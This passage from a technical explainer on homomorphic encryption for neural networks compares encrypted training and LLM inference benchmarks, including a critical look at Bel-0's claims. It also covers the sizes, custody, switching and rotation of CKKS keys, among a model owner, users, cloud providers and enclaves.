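This only makes sense if the base model is public, because a client can recover the whole matrix W by encrypting one input for each position, with a 1 in that position and zeros everywhere else. Each decrypted answer is one row of W.

### Training every weight

Training a network from scratch starts with a forward pass, as in inference. The server then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. If the data are encrypted, weights that started out unencrypted become encrypted at the first update. Only the data owner's secret key can decrypt the trained model, so a company that trained a model on a customer's encrypted data could not read the weights.

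In *Towards Deep Neural Network Training on Encrypted Data* (2019), Nandakumar, Ratha and colleagues made what they believed was the first attempt to train a neural network on encrypted data without help from the key holder. Their network for recognising handwritten digits had 2,778 weights. With encryption settings too weak to be secure, one update from 60 images took 9 hours and 24 minutes on one processor thread and 40 minutes on 30 threads. At 40 minutes per update, one pass over the 60,000 training images would have taken about 28 days.

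They ran only one update under encryption. Their reported 96% accuracy comes from training the same network unencrypted at the same low numerical precision. They estimated that encrypted training was four or five orders of magnitude slower than ordinary training.

The backward pass needs each weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped. In *Neural Network Training With Homomorphic Encryption*, Mihara, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2020) showed that a server can do this with rotations alone, which use no levels, if it stores the matrix by diagonals. In the earlier 4 × 4 example, rotating the diagonal (3, 1, 4, 1) by one place gives (1, 4, 1, 3), which is a diagonal of the swapped matrix. In their test on a data set of 150 flowers, the server sent the weights to the key holder after every batch to decrypt and encrypt again.

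*POSEIDON* (Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2020) trained larger networks by dividing the work among the data owners. Each party keeps its data and calculates updates to a shared, encrypted model, and the parties refresh the ciphertexts together, which avoids ordinary bootstrapping. The weights stay hidden from every party, even if all but one collude. Ten parties trained a three-layer network on the 60,000 images of digits in 1.4 hours, and 50 parties trained a network on CIFAR-10 in 175 hours. The parties have to take part throughout, so a company can't use this approach to hand the whole job to a rented cloud.

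*ReBoot* (Pirillo and Colombo, 2025) returns to training on a single server, using CKKS with bootstrapping. Each block of layers learns from its own error, so the server doesn't have to pass one error back through the whole network, which shortens the chain of multiplications. Pirillo and Colombo report training up to 8.83 times faster than earlier encrypted systems.

*GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) reports what seems to be the largest recent training run on a single server with published timings. The network has 6,784 weights, with 196 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and 16 outputs. The images, labels, weights and gradients were all encrypted. Ten passes over 4,800 digit images took 2,967 seconds on one RTX 4090 GPU. The network reached 90.35% accuracy, compared with 90.41% for the same training without encryption.

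The GPU accounts for most of this speed. The first 100 updates took 293 seconds on the GPU and 14,268 seconds on a CPU. The full run took 40.6 hours on the CPU, while Mihara estimates that Pirillo and Colombo's software would take 47.6 hours. Mihara also calculates that their software's settings fall somewhat short of the usual 128-bit security standard.

In the first attempt, the server processed 60 images in 40 minutes. Seven years later, it processed 48,000 images in 49 minutes, this time at a secure setting, though the network was only 2.4 times as large.

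### The distance to current models

At the speed of Mihara's run, training Llama 3 8B would take one GPU roughly 35 billion years. This estimate assumes that training time is proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of examples, and it counts each token as one example. Mihara's run processed 6,784 × 48,000 weight-examples in 2,967 seconds, or about 110,000 per second. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which makes 1.2 × 10²³ weight-examples.

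That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because such a small network uses each ciphertext and bootstrap inefficiently. *Felid*'s model has about 14 million weights in its layers and processes 16 × 128 tokens in 651 seconds, or about 45 million weight-examples per second, counting each token as an example. At that speed, training Llama 3 8B would take 85 million GPU-years. This figure is too optimistic, because nearly all of *Felid*'s weights are unencrypted and never change.

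Meta reports that training the model without encryption took about 1.3 million GPU-hours, or roughly 150 GPU-years. By these estimates, encrypted training would take between half a million and more than 200 million times as long. Memory would also be a problem, because common optimizers keep two running averages for every weight. Adding these to the 3.2 TB estimated earlier for the encrypted weights would bring the total to nearly 10 TB.

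Fine-tuning is much closer to feasible. At *Felid*'s speed, one pass over a million tokens with Llama 3 8B would take about six GPU-years, or two days on 1,000 GPUs if the work divided perfectly. The server would still hold the 8 billion base weights in plaintext.

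## How fast encrypted inference runs today

The fastest encrypted language models hide the user's prompt but leave the weights readable to the server. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for running encrypted models on several GPUs, states this assumption. Encrypting the weights too would take longer, so the times below are a best case for a model owner who rents an untrusted cloud.

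A language model answers in two stages. It processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer, then generates the remaining tokens one by one. Some groups have timed only the prompt stage, including Jayashankar and colleagues, and You, Yang and colleagues (2026), whose *TurboFHE* compiler decides how to divide encrypted work among GPUs. The Belgian company Belfort has timed both stages for Bel-0, an encrypted chatbot announced in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026).

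| Date | System | Model | GPUs | Encrypted prompt tokens | Time to first token | Time per further token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Moon and colleagues | BERT-Base | 1 A100 | 128 | 602 s (whole run) | None |
| December 2025 | *Cerium*, first version | Llama 3 8B | 8 B200 | 128 | 134 s | Not measured |
| January 2026 | *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* | Llama 2 7B | 8 RTX 4090 | Last 128 of 4,096 | 85 s | 33 s |
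| 2026 | Talk on *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* | Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B | 8 RTX 5090 | 128 | 15 s | 1 s |
| September 2026 | *Cerium*, revised | Llama 3 8B | 8 B200 | 128 | 43 s | Not measured |
| November 2026 | *TurboFHE* | Llama 3 8B | 8 RTX PRO 6000 | 128 | 21.6 s | Not measured |
| 30 November 2026 | Bel-0 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 B200 | Up to 128 | Under 5 s | 0.5 to 0.6 s |

BERT-Base classifies text instead of generating it, so it produces no further tokens. Both Llama models appear by name in the slides of the 2026 talk at FHE.org, a forum for homomorphic encryption researchers.

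An answer of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, would take 56 minutes at the January speeds, just under two minutes at the speeds in the talk, and about one minute with Bel-0.

Much of this progress came from better software. Moon and colleagues ran BERT-Base in 602 seconds on a single A100. Jayashankar and colleagues later needed 66 seconds on the same type of GPU, and You and colleagues needed 24.6 seconds using Moon's published method. The second version of *Cerium* was three times faster than the first on the same eight B200s.

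A model's size is a poor predictor of how fast it runs under encryption. Kanpak and Unat took 544 seconds per token to run GPT-2 small on one H100, although the model has about a sixtieth as many weights as Llama 3 8B.

### Bel-0

Bel-0 runs a model whose weights Meta has published, so Belfort has no weights to hide. *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 32 layers and the choice of the next token run under encryption. The system uses CKKS at a stated 128-bit security level and keeps Meta's original weights, without retraining the model to suit the encryption.

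Belfort's chief executive, De Poorter, writes that the system is the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data and is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. Michiel Van Beirendonck, the chief technology officer, says it is also the first to exceed one token per second.

The claimed 20-fold speedup doesn't match the 2026 talk, which reported one second per token on eight consumer GPUs. Bel-0's announced speed of two tokens per second is only twice as fast, on much more expensive hardware, and Belfort's *Current limitations* page gives a lower speed of 1.7 tokens per second. Bel-0 is more than 50 times faster than the prototype in the January paper, which took 33 seconds per token, so the speedup depends almost entirely on which prototype is used for comparison. The claim about exceeding one token per second may still be literally true, since the earlier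 system reached that speed without clearly passing it.

The claim that Bel-0 was first has a real basis, because the earlier system encrypts only the private part of a prompt and processes the public part in readable form. However, that private part can be 128 tokens long, the same as the longest prompt Bel-0 accepts. When You and colleagues rebuilt the prompt stage of a later version, they used 128 private tokens and only two public ones, which serve as a prefix. A question short enough for Bel-0 would therefore fit entirely into the encrypted part of the older design. Fan and colleagues had also released their open-source encrypted Llama 3 8B two months before Bel-0. Bel-0 seems to be the first such model that anyone could try on a public website, and its published times are the fastest for a model of this size.

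Belfort says its system can handle at most 513 tokens across a prompt and its answer, and retains nothing from one exchange to the next. All eight GPUs serve one user at a time. The system also has no way to prove that the server ran the correct model.

The public preview doesn't provide the privacy that the announcement describes. De Poorter writes that only the user holds the key, but Belfort states on its limitations page that all preview users share one secret key and that an appendix gives the seed used to generate it. Anyone who obtains a ciphertext can therefore decrypt it. 4Nieuws' *Belfort AI* (2026) relays a report by the magazine WIRED that the shared key sits on Belfort's own server. The chat page warns people not to submit real sensitive data. Belfort says that testers have also run the system with individual keys, so the method itself doesn't require a shared key.

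The shortcut saves a lot of storage because each secret key needs its own set of evaluation keys, about 45 GB in size. A user would have to upload that set once, which would take 48 minutes at the 15.6 MB per second that Jin and colleagues used for a long-distance connection. After that, an encrypted request uses only about 0.5 MB of traffic, or 1.4 MB if the server streams back a 100-token answer.

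WIRED's reporter received some answers that were partly or wholly wrong, according to Le Fil IA's *Belfort Labs dévoile Bel-0, un prototype de chatbot chiffré* (2026), an automated summary of the article. Encryption may have little to do with this, since Llama 3.1 8B is a small model by current standards and makes plenty of mistakes even when it runs unencrypted.

Belfort recommends Bel-0 for jobs that can run overnight, such as classifying documents or extracting fields. If a classification needs only one output token and takes five seconds, the eight GPUs could handle 5,760 short texts in eight hours. Each text and its instructions must together fit in 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which rules out most contracts and medical records.

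### Why published figures disagree

**Partial encryption.** The systems in the January paper and *Cerium* both encrypt 128 tokens. The January paper's prompt is 32 times longer, at 4,096 tokens, but the rest of its tokens are public. The cloud still has to compare every encrypted token with the public ones, and each comparison gives an encrypted result. But these comparisons multiply a ciphertext by a plaintext, which takes much less time than comparing two encrypted tokens.

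Some systems encrypt only part of the model's computation. Abdennebi, Kara and Lahlou (2026) encrypt only some of the layers in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption on Llama 3 model for privacy preserving LLM inference*, so their speed is a poor guide to that of a fully encrypted model. The revised *Cerium* takes 43 seconds to produce the first token, an average of about 1.3 seconds for each of Llama's 32 layers. At that speed, a system that encrypted one layer and ran the other 31 normally would produce its first token in less than two seconds.

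Such a system also has to decrypt the values that pass from an encrypted layer to an ordinary one. If the cloud then runs the ordinary layer, it can read those values and may be able to work out the prompt from them. Readers should therefore check how many layers a very fast figure for "Llama 3 under homomorphic encryption" covers, and who decrypts the values passed between layers.

**Batching.** Many papers report an *amortised* time, which is the total run time divided by the number of inputs processed. If a server processes eight inputs together in 80 seconds, the amortised time is ten seconds, but every result takes the full 80 seconds. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* cites an amortised time of 51.84 seconds per token for NEXUS, an earlier system that ran Llama 3 8B with eight input tokens on four A100s.

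Converting such figures to another prompt length adds more uncertainty. At 51.84 seconds per token, 128 tokens would take 6,636 seconds. Jayashankar and colleagues scale the NEXUS result to 128 tokens and get 13,271 seconds, twice as long, and they use that number to claim an 85.6-fold speedup. They also note that NEXUS added up the times of separate components instead of timing a complete run.

*Latency* is how long one user waits, and *throughput* is how much work the hardware completes in a given time. Ordinary chatbots are cheap to run because one GPU serves many users at once. Bel-0 uses eight GPUs to serve one user, so its latency looks much better than its throughput.

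Belfort projects from benchmarks that several users sharing one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about $360 per million tokens. It plans to offer multi-user serving in 2027. GPU memory could limit this sharing, because a B200 has about 180 GB and the evaluation keys of four users would fill it. The server could keep the keys in its main memory and load them when needed, but it would then have to move tens of gigabytes whenever it switched users.

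### How large the gap is

Al Badawi and colleagues put the slowdown at roughly 10,000 times. Le Fil IA reports that WIRED found Bel-0 only about 70 times slower than an ordinary model, at two words per second against about 140. Both figures can be right because they compare different things.

For comparison, Jayashankar and colleagues also timed Llama 3 8B without encryption. One B200 processed the 128-token prompt in about 0.02 seconds. GPU time in this table is elapsed time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

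| Encrypted run | Elapsed time, relative to an unencrypted run | GPU time, relative to an unencrypted run |
|---|---|---|
| *Cerium*, prompt, one B200 | 12,000 times | 12,000 times |
| *Cerium*, prompt, eight B200s | 2,150 times | 17,200 times |
| Bel-0, prompt, eight B200s | Up to 250 times | Up to 2,000 times |
| Bel-0, each further token (WIRED) | 70 times | 560 times, if the ordinary model used one similar GPU |

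The factor of 70 applies to text generation, the stage in which ordinary models use their hardware least efficiently. When a GPU generates text for one person, it has to read all the weights from memory for each token, and its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. In the prompt stage, it reads the weights once and applies them to 128 tokens, processing 6,400 tokens per second. An encrypted model requires so much arithmetic that generation leaves the hardware no comparable idle time.

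The 560 in the last row is close to WIRED's estimate, reported by 4Nieuws, that Bel-0 costs about 600 times as much as an ordinary model. The gap would be larger if the ordinary model's provider served many people from each GPU. Even so, Bel-0 needs perhaps a sixth as much GPU time for a prompt as *Cerium* on one B200, so the spring 2026 factor of 10,000 now looks somewhat too high for the best system.

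The gap is much smaller for an owner who would otherwise run the model on a CPU. The 43 seconds that *Cerium* reports on eight B200s is about 29 times the 1.5 seconds the same prompt takes unencrypted on a CPU.

### Where the time and memory go

Refreshing ciphertexts, or bootstrapping, takes a large share of the time, but not always the largest. In *Cerium*, Llama 3 8B needs 5,890 bootstraps for a 128-token prompt. At 14.5 milliseconds each on a B200, they would account for about 85 of the 241 seconds on a single GPU, or 35%. BERT-Base needs 997 bootstraps, which would take about half of its 28.3-second run.

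With only one token, multiplying by the weights takes over. *MOAI* breaks down the GPU time for one layer of Llama 3 8B as follows:

| Step | GPU time |
|---|---|
| Attention, including queries, keys and values | 1.57 s |
| Attention output matrix | 0.18 s |
| Feed-forward network, two matrices on the way in | 12.22 s |
| SiLU | 0.82 s |
| Feed-forward network, matrix on the way out | 5.93 s |
| Three rounds of bootstrapping | 3.36 s |

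The separately listed multiplications by weight matrices take 18.3 of the 24.1 seconds, or 76%, and bootstrapping takes 14%. All these weights are unencrypted. Encrypting them would probably slow text generation more than prompt processing, because a matrix has the same number of weights whether it processes one token or 128, while the number of values that bootstrapping must refresh grows with the number of tokens.

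Memory is an equally serious constraint. Jayashankar and colleagues found that the 16 GB of weights in Llama 3 8B would grow to 112 TB, or 14,000 bytes per weight, once encoded as polynomials for their layout. Much of this is repetition. A ciphertext holds values from many tokens, and the same weight has to multiply all of them, so the matching plaintext contains many copies of that weight.

*Cerium* removes the copies by having the server store only the non-zero coefficients of each polynomial, which loses no information. If a list of slots repeats a short pattern, most coefficients of its polynomial are zero. For example, eight slots that repeat the same two real numbers four times give a polynomial with at most four non-zero coefficients out of 16. Storing only these coefficients reduced the size of the weights from 112 TB to 982 GB for Llama 3 8B and from 1.5 TB to 16.6 GB for BERT-Base.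 It also cut BERT-Base's running time from 266 to 82 seconds, since the GPU had less data to fetch.

This compression works only on unencrypted weights. The polynomials in a ciphertext look random whatever they contain, so they have no zero coefficients to leave out. Encrypted in the uncompressed layout, the weights would take about 224 TB. The 3.2 TB estimated earlier assumes a layout without copies, which would need more rotations or other rearrangements during the computation.

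Even 982 GB exceeds the memory of any single GPU. *Cerium* keeps the weights in the server's main memory and copies each layer's weights to the GPUs shortly before they are needed, while the evaluation keys stay on the GPUs. When the GPU's automatic memory system handled the transfers instead, the run took 12 times as long (3,334 seconds instead of 275).

### What GPUs have measured

GPUs have produced by far the largest measured speedup for encrypted language models. *EncryptedLLM*, a 2025 system, ran a forward pass of GPT-2 more than 200 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU.

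The best GPU for ordinary AI isn't necessarily the best for encrypted AI. Homomorphic encryption needs exact integer arithmetic, but AI chips get most of their speed from low-precision multiplication. You et al. list 120 trillion 32-bit integer operations per second for the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, and 33.5 trillion for the H100. Eight RTX PRO 6000s processed the Llama prompt in 21.6 seconds, and eight H100s took 25.3 seconds. The difference is small despite the workstation card's faster arithmetic because the H100 can fetch data from memory about twice as fast.

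Adding GPUs speeds up inference less than proportionally. In the same tests, eight cards were about four times as fast as one. A single bootstrap sped up even less, from 18.8 milliseconds on one H100 to 11.5 on eight. The server can give each GPU the remainders for some of the primes that make up the modulus, but key switching has to combine the remainders for all the primes, so the GPUs repeatedly stop to exchange data. On RTX 4090s, which had a slow connection to each other, splitting a bootstrap did not make it faster.

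A server can avoid these exchanges by running separate bootstraps on each GPU, but a model often has to finish one bootstrap before starting the next. You et al. found long chains of this kind in softmax and normalisation. A cloud can therefore increase throughput by adding GPUs, but it can't keep reducing one user's waiting time this way.

Researchers have also started using other AI chips. *AscendFHE* (2026) implements encrypted BERT-Base and Llama 3 8B on Huawei's Ascend 910B3. Its main technique passes data more directly between parts of the chip, giving a modest speedup of up to 1.15 times on a core polynomial operation.

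### Dedicated chips

Dedicated chips could in principle be faster, since their designers can devote most of the circuitry to arithmetic on large-integer polynomials. Jayashankar and colleagues compared eight B200 GPUs with three published chip designs. The GPUs matched CraterLake and took at most 2.3 times as long as ARK and 4.4 times as long as Cinnamon, which spreads the work over several chips. But the times for all three designs come from simulations, not working chips. Jayashankar and colleagues add that these designs follow a fixed schedule and can't load data from external memory the way a model as large as Llama 3 8B requires.

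DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding work on hardware for homomorphic encryption in 2021, and Intel leads one of the teams. Speed-ups for this hardware often use a CPU as the baseline, which can overstate the benefit to a cloud that already has GPUs. If a chip runs an operation 1,000 times faster than a CPU and a GPU runs it 200 times faster, the chip is five times faster than the GPU. A language model may also speed up by less than the individual operations do, because it has to move terabytes of weights as well.

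Niobium, another hardware company, offers a cloud service called the Fog. The software project *fhe-llm-demo* prepares a tiny question-answering model for the Fog and, unusually, encrypts the weights as well as the question. The model has a vocabulary of 65 tokens and has memorised 20 questions and their answers. It returned the correct answer, "paris", in a local simulation, which tests the software but does not show how fast Niobium's hardware would run a useful model.

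Cornami's *Post-Quantum Private LLM* advertises "Speed and Security, Without Trade-offs", which is a sales promise, not a benchmark. Belfort's own chip is still a plan, and an EU innovation programme is funding its development, according to CORDIS's *Enabling cost, energy and time efficient fully homomorphic encryption*. De Poorter says dedicated hardware should make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house by 2029. Belfort also intends to move to models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. Its present lead rests on ordinary GPUs, so no measurements support either goal yet.

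Lim and colleagues judged in 2026 that existing encrypted language models "remain far from practical deployment". Jayashankar and colleagues are more optimistic about tasks where a delay of tens of seconds matters little. They suggest that a hospital could use encrypted inference to assess genetic risks, or that a law firm could use it to search a client's documents. In both examples, the client's data is protected from the company that runs the model, but the model is not protected from the company that runs the machines.

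### Services in wide use

Homomorphic encryption already runs on many phones, but for much smaller computations. Since iOS 18, released in 2024, Apple has used it to let an iPhone look up an unknown caller without revealing the number to the server. Apple also uses it to recognise landmarks in photos. Microsoft's Edge browser uses it to check saved passwords against lists of leaked ones.

A simple encrypted look-up works the same way as fetching the table row for an encrypted token. To get the third of four entries, the user sends encryptions of 0, 0, 1 and 0, and the server multiplies each by the corresponding entry and adds the results. Practical systems compress the query so the user doesn't have to send one ciphertext per entry.

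To identify a landmark, the phone first runs a small neural network, without encryption, to turn part of the photo into a list of numbers. It encrypts the list and sends it to the server, which compares it with the unencrypted lists in its database by multiplying and adding. The phone decrypts the resulting scores and picks the best match, so the server never has to find a maximum under encryption.

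Comparing a list of 128 numbers with 100,000 landmarks takes 12.8 million multiplications, while Llama 3 8B needs about 8 billion for each token. The difference in depth matters even more. The comparison takes a single round of multiplications by unencrypted numbers, so the server needs no bootstrapping and can use small ciphertexts, whereas Llama 3 8B has to run 32 layers in sequence for every token.

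## The keys, and who can be trusted with the secret one

A phone that looks up a landmark under encryption reads the answer itself, so it is the obvious holder of the secret key. Fan and colleagues likewise leave the key with the user of their encrypted Llama 3 8B, and treat the weights as public. If the weights are secret as well, a single key decrypts both the owner's model and the user's questions, so it is hard to find anyone who should hold it.

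### The keys and their sizes

*KeyMemRT Compiler and Runtime* (Ünay, Franke and Woodruff, 2026) reports a measured size of about 130 MB for one rotation key with N = 65,536 and 30 levels. The other sizes in this table are estimates for the same setting.

| Key | What it does | Who holds it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key | Decrypts, and generates the other keys | Depends on who trusts whom | 16 KB |
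| Public key | Encrypts weights and inputs | Anyone | 33 MB |
| Relinearisation key | Brings a product of two ciphertexts back to two parts | Cloud | 130 MB |
| Rotation keys | Shift the slots, with one key per distance | Cloud | 130 MB each |
| Conjugation key | Turns complex numbers into their mirror images during bootstrapping | Cloud | 130 MB |
| Two switching keys for a sparser secret | Make some versions of bootstrapping cheaper | Cloud | Up to 130 MB each |

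The secret key is small because its entries are only −1, 0 or 1. An evaluation key is thousands of times larger because it consists of several ciphertexts with an enlarged modulus. For example, a key made of three ciphertexts takes up 132 MB with a modulus of 42 primes and eight bytes per coefficient for each prime.

Bootstrapping mostly uses rotation keys, plus the conjugation key. In the GPU method described in *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026), the cloud also switches each ciphertext to a secret with fewer non-zero entries just before bootstrapping, and back afterwards. The sparser secret limits the unwanted multiples that appear when the cloud raises the modulus.

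Rotation keys take up most of the space. In tests by Ünay and colleagues, small networks that didn't need bootstrapping used 27 to 117 of them, or 3.5 to 15.2 GB. ResNet-50 used 442, or 57.5 GB. Keys for all 32,767 possible rotation distances would take 4.3 TB. The cloud could instead combine rotations of 1, 2, 4 and so on to reach any distance, which would require only 15 keys, or 2 GB. But Fhelipe, a compiler that does this, produced programs that ran 1.7 to 2.5 times slower. Ünay and colleagues keep the keys on disk and load each one shortly before the program uses it.

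Encrypting the weights doesn't add another kind of key. The cloud already needs the relinearisation key to evaluate polynomials on encrypted values.

Whoever holds the secret key normally has to generate the evaluation keys and upload them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) report in *Rotation Key Reduction for Client-Server Systems of Deep Neural Network* that the rotation keys for ResNet-18 took 145 seconds to generate on a personal computer and took up 115.7 GB. At the long-distance speed of 15.6 MB per second, uploading them would take two hours. They have the server make most of the keys instead. A rotation key is itself a ciphertext, so the server can rotate it with another rotation key to get the key for the combined distance. The client then uploads only 2.91 GB, or 1.54 GB if the server builds the keys in three stages instead of two.

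### Why the cloud may hold the evaluation keys

The key holder makes the evaluation keys from the secret key, s, and encrypts their contents. The relinearisation key encrypts s² under s, and each rotation key encrypts a rearranged copy of s. If the encryption hides its contents, the cloud learns nothing useful from either kind of key.

However, the usual security proofs only cover messages that an attacker could have come up with, which excludes messages containing the secret key. *Learning with Errors, Circular Security, and Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) gives a simple example of a secure scheme modified to output the message unencrypted if it is the secret key. The modified scheme is still secure for ordinary messages, since nobody will guess the key, but encrypting the key once reveals it. The assumption that a real scheme has no such weakness is called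 *circular security*.

The earlier example shows why it is safe to give the cloud an encryption of s itself. With the key 7, the modulus 1000 and Δ = 50, the pair (123, 863) is an encryption of zero with an error of 2. Anyone can subtract 50 from its first part to get (73, 863). This decrypts to 863 − 7 × 73 = 352, and 352/50 rounds to 7, which is the secret key. The cloud could therefore have made an encryption of s without knowing s, so it learns nothing from receiving one.

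No such trick is known for s². Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan prove security for linear functions of the key and state a conjecture for quadratic ones, which would be enough for several of the main early schemes, but nobody has proved it. They point out that cryptographers haven't published challenge problems to test such assumptions, as they did for RSA, and that researchers soon broke a supposedly similar assumption used in program obfuscation. Their results don't directly cover CKKS's rotation keys or the polynomial version of learning with errors that CKKS uses.

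The number of keys seems to matter less than what they contain. Köstler and Guimarães estimate that their settings give at least 128 bits of security even if an attacker gets unlimited samples, for example from many published keys. But such estimates treat every key as an ordinary sample, and *Beyond LWE* (2026) warns that evaluation keys can't automatically be treated that way because they encrypt functions of the secret key.

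A computation with a fixed number of levels can avoid the circular security assumption by switching to a new secret key at each level, so that each key is encrypted only under the next. This takes many more evaluation keys, and bootstrapping normally returns to a key that the cloud has already used. A construction announced by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2023) achieves fully homomorphic encryption without circular security, but it is a theoretical result. In practice, an owner who uploads CKKS evaluation keys relies on the hardness of learning with errors and on the absence of a known attack.

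### Who could hold the only secret key

The model owner can hold the secret key. The owner encrypts the weights and publishes the public key, and users encrypt their questions with it. This works well if the owner is the only user, as in Lauter and colleagues' example of an investment firm.

If the users are outside customers, the owner could decrypt every question they send. The customers would have to trust the cloud not to give the owner their ciphertexts, but the owner is the cloud's client and may be able to download them from its rented storage. The owner also has to be available to decrypt each answer. A customer can mask the encrypted answer with a random number before the owner decrypts it, but this hides the answer only if the owner can't get the original ciphertext from the cloud.

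If **the user** holds the secret key, the model's owner has to encrypt the weights under the user's key, because the cloud can't directly multiply ciphertexts made under different keys. With many users, the owner must either give them all the same secret key or upload a separate copy of the weights for each. For a model with 8 billion weights, each copy could be 3.2 TB, which would take 57 hours to upload at 15.6 MB per second.

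In either case, a user who obtains the encrypted weights can decrypt them, so the owner has to trust the cloud not to share them with users. If the service is open to the public, the cloud's staff can sign up as users. They would then have both the encrypted weights and the key, so the encryption would not protect the weights from the cloud.

In *HE-MAN*, the user normally generates the secret key. The paper concludes that a cloud running the encrypted model can't learn anything private, but if the user still held the key, that would be true only as long as the user and the cloud didn't cooperate.

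An independent company could generate the keys, give the public key to the owner and the users, and give the evaluation keys to the cloud. The company would decrypt each answer and send it to the user over an ordinary secure connection. The user could hide the answer from the company by adding a random number, as before.

The owner and the users would both have to trust this company, because it could read all the weights and inputs if it worked with the cloud. It would also have to be online whenever someone wanted an answer. The company can't tell an encrypted answer from an encrypted weight, so it would have to rely on the cloud to send it only answers.

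### Switching a ciphertext to another key

Key switching seems to let the third party go offline. The third party could give the cloud a switching key for each user, and the cloud could then convert each answer to that user's key without decrypting it. Cryptographers call this *proxy re-encryption*.

Suppose the third party's secret key is 7 and the user's is 11. The ciphertext (123, 63) encrypts 4 under the key 7. To make the switching key, the third party encrypts 7, 70 and 700 under the user's key, without multiplying them by Δ. With small errors added, the three ciphertexts are (200, 208), (345, 864) and (618, 499).

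The cloud multiplies these pairs by the matching digits of 123 (3, 2 and 1), adds the results, and subtracts the total from (0, 63) to get (92, 212) modulo 1000. The user computes 212 − 92·11 = −800, which is 200 modulo 1000, and divides by 50 to get 4. The cloud does not learn the message or either key.

But the user can also decrypt the switching key. The pair (618, 499) gives 499 − 618·11, which is 701 modulo 1000, and 701/100 rounds to 7, the third party's secret key, which decrypts all the weights. A user would only need to get the switching key from the cloud, and a cloud that signed up as a user would already have it. The third party therefore has to stay online and convert the answers itself.

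### Keeping the key in an enclave

An enclave on the rented server can take the third party's place and is available whenever the server is. Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Practical Privacy-Preserving Solution for Outsourced Neural Network Inference*, designed such a system for a model owner, users and a cloud that don't trust one another. It works as follows:

1. The model owner checks that the enclave is genuine and runs the expected program, a procedure called *attestation*. The owner then gives it the network's layout and an ordinary encryption key for messages between them.
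2. The enclave generates the CKKS keys, with two levels for each layer of the network. Only the enclave keeps the secret key.
3. The owner encrypts the weights and uploads them to the untrusted part of the server, which gets the evaluation keys from the enclave.
4. The user also checks the enclave, gives it an ordinary encryption key and uploads an encrypted input.
5. The untrusted processor runs the network on the encrypted weights and input.
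6. The enclave decrypts the result, encrypts it with the user's ordinary key and sends it back.

Neither the owner nor the user gets the secret key, so neither can read the other's data even with all the cloud's files.

An enclave that everyone trusts with the key could also run the whole network without homomorphic encryption. Liu and Zhang object that enclaves had too little memory, commonly 128 MB and at most 512 GB, and couldn't use GPUs. Some newer GPUs have protected modes, so this objection is weaker than it was in 2022. Liu and Zhang's design also leaves attackers less code to target, because the enclave only has to run a short program.

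*Integrating Homomorphic Encryption and Trusted Execution Technology* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) describes their later system, which also trains the encrypted model. Each update adds noise to the weights, so the enclave periodically decrypts and re-encrypts them, which restores all their levels without bootstrapping. The owner and the data providers can go offline while the cloud keeps improving the model. In tests on a single processor core, accuracy rose somewhat more slowly than in training without encryption.

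*Bifrost* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the enclave much more of the work. A GPU or other accelerator outside the enclave multiplies encrypted values by the large weight matrices. The enclave computes the non-linear functions without encryption, handles part of the attention step and refreshes ciphertexts by decrypting and re-encrypting them. In the Bifrost+ variant, the enclave also processes the whole prompt, so the accelerator helps only with generating the answer.

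Chen and colleagues project that Llama 3 8B would take 283 seconds to run, about a tenth of the time for an earlier system called Euston. The projection is not far below the 366 seconds that Fan and colleagues measured on one H100 without an enclave, though the conditions may differ. In actual runs of much smaller models, Bifrost+ cut the time to the first token by a factor of 15 to 53. *Bifrost* is also meant to protect prompts, so its speed doesn't show how fast a model with encrypted weights would run.

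In all these designs, anyone who extracts the secret key from the enclave can decrypt every ciphertext the cloud has kept. The owner again has to trust the chip maker, which homomorphic encryption was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Storing, replacing and losing the key

Before anyone can generate keys, the model owner has to work out how many levels the model needs. In *HE-MAN*, the owner does this with sample data and sends the resulting settings to the user, who generates the keys. With CKKS, the settings reveal the largest number of successive multiplications in the model, but not its weights.

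Companies often store valuable keys in a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key internally without releasing it. A 16 KB secret key is small enough to fit, and decryption takes little computation. The cloud can first shrink the encrypted result to about 1 MB by reducing it to a 60-bit modulus, and the module then needs only one polynomial multiplication and a subtraction. But these modules are generally built for standard algorithms such as RSA and AES. A module that can't run custom code could protect the key in storage, but would have to release it to another computer for every decryption.

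Security policies often require companies to replace their keys regularly, which is usually called "key rotation" but is unrelated to rotating slots. The owner of a model with 8 billion weights could encrypt the original weights under a new key and upload at least 1.6 TB, even with the first half of each ciphertext compressed to a seed. Or the owner could send the cloud a switching key of about 130 MB, which the cloud would use to convert all 244,000 ciphertexts to the new key. At the speeds in *FEnc²*, the conversion would take about 20 minutes. The cloud also needs a new set of evaluation keys.

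Replacing the key doesn't protect weights that the cloud has already stored under the old one. If the old key leaks, a cloud that kept the old ciphertexts can still decrypt the weights. A new key protects only later inputs and later versions of the model. Converting the old ciphertexts to the new key creates another risk, because the switching key contains the old secret key encrypted under the new one, so anyone who has the switching key and steals the new key can recover the old key too.

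To revoke a user's access, the owner can ask the cloud to delete the evaluation keys, but can't check that it did. Whoever holds the secret key can still refuse to decrypt any more answers, though. As long as that key hasn't leaked, this makes the encrypted model useless to everyone else.

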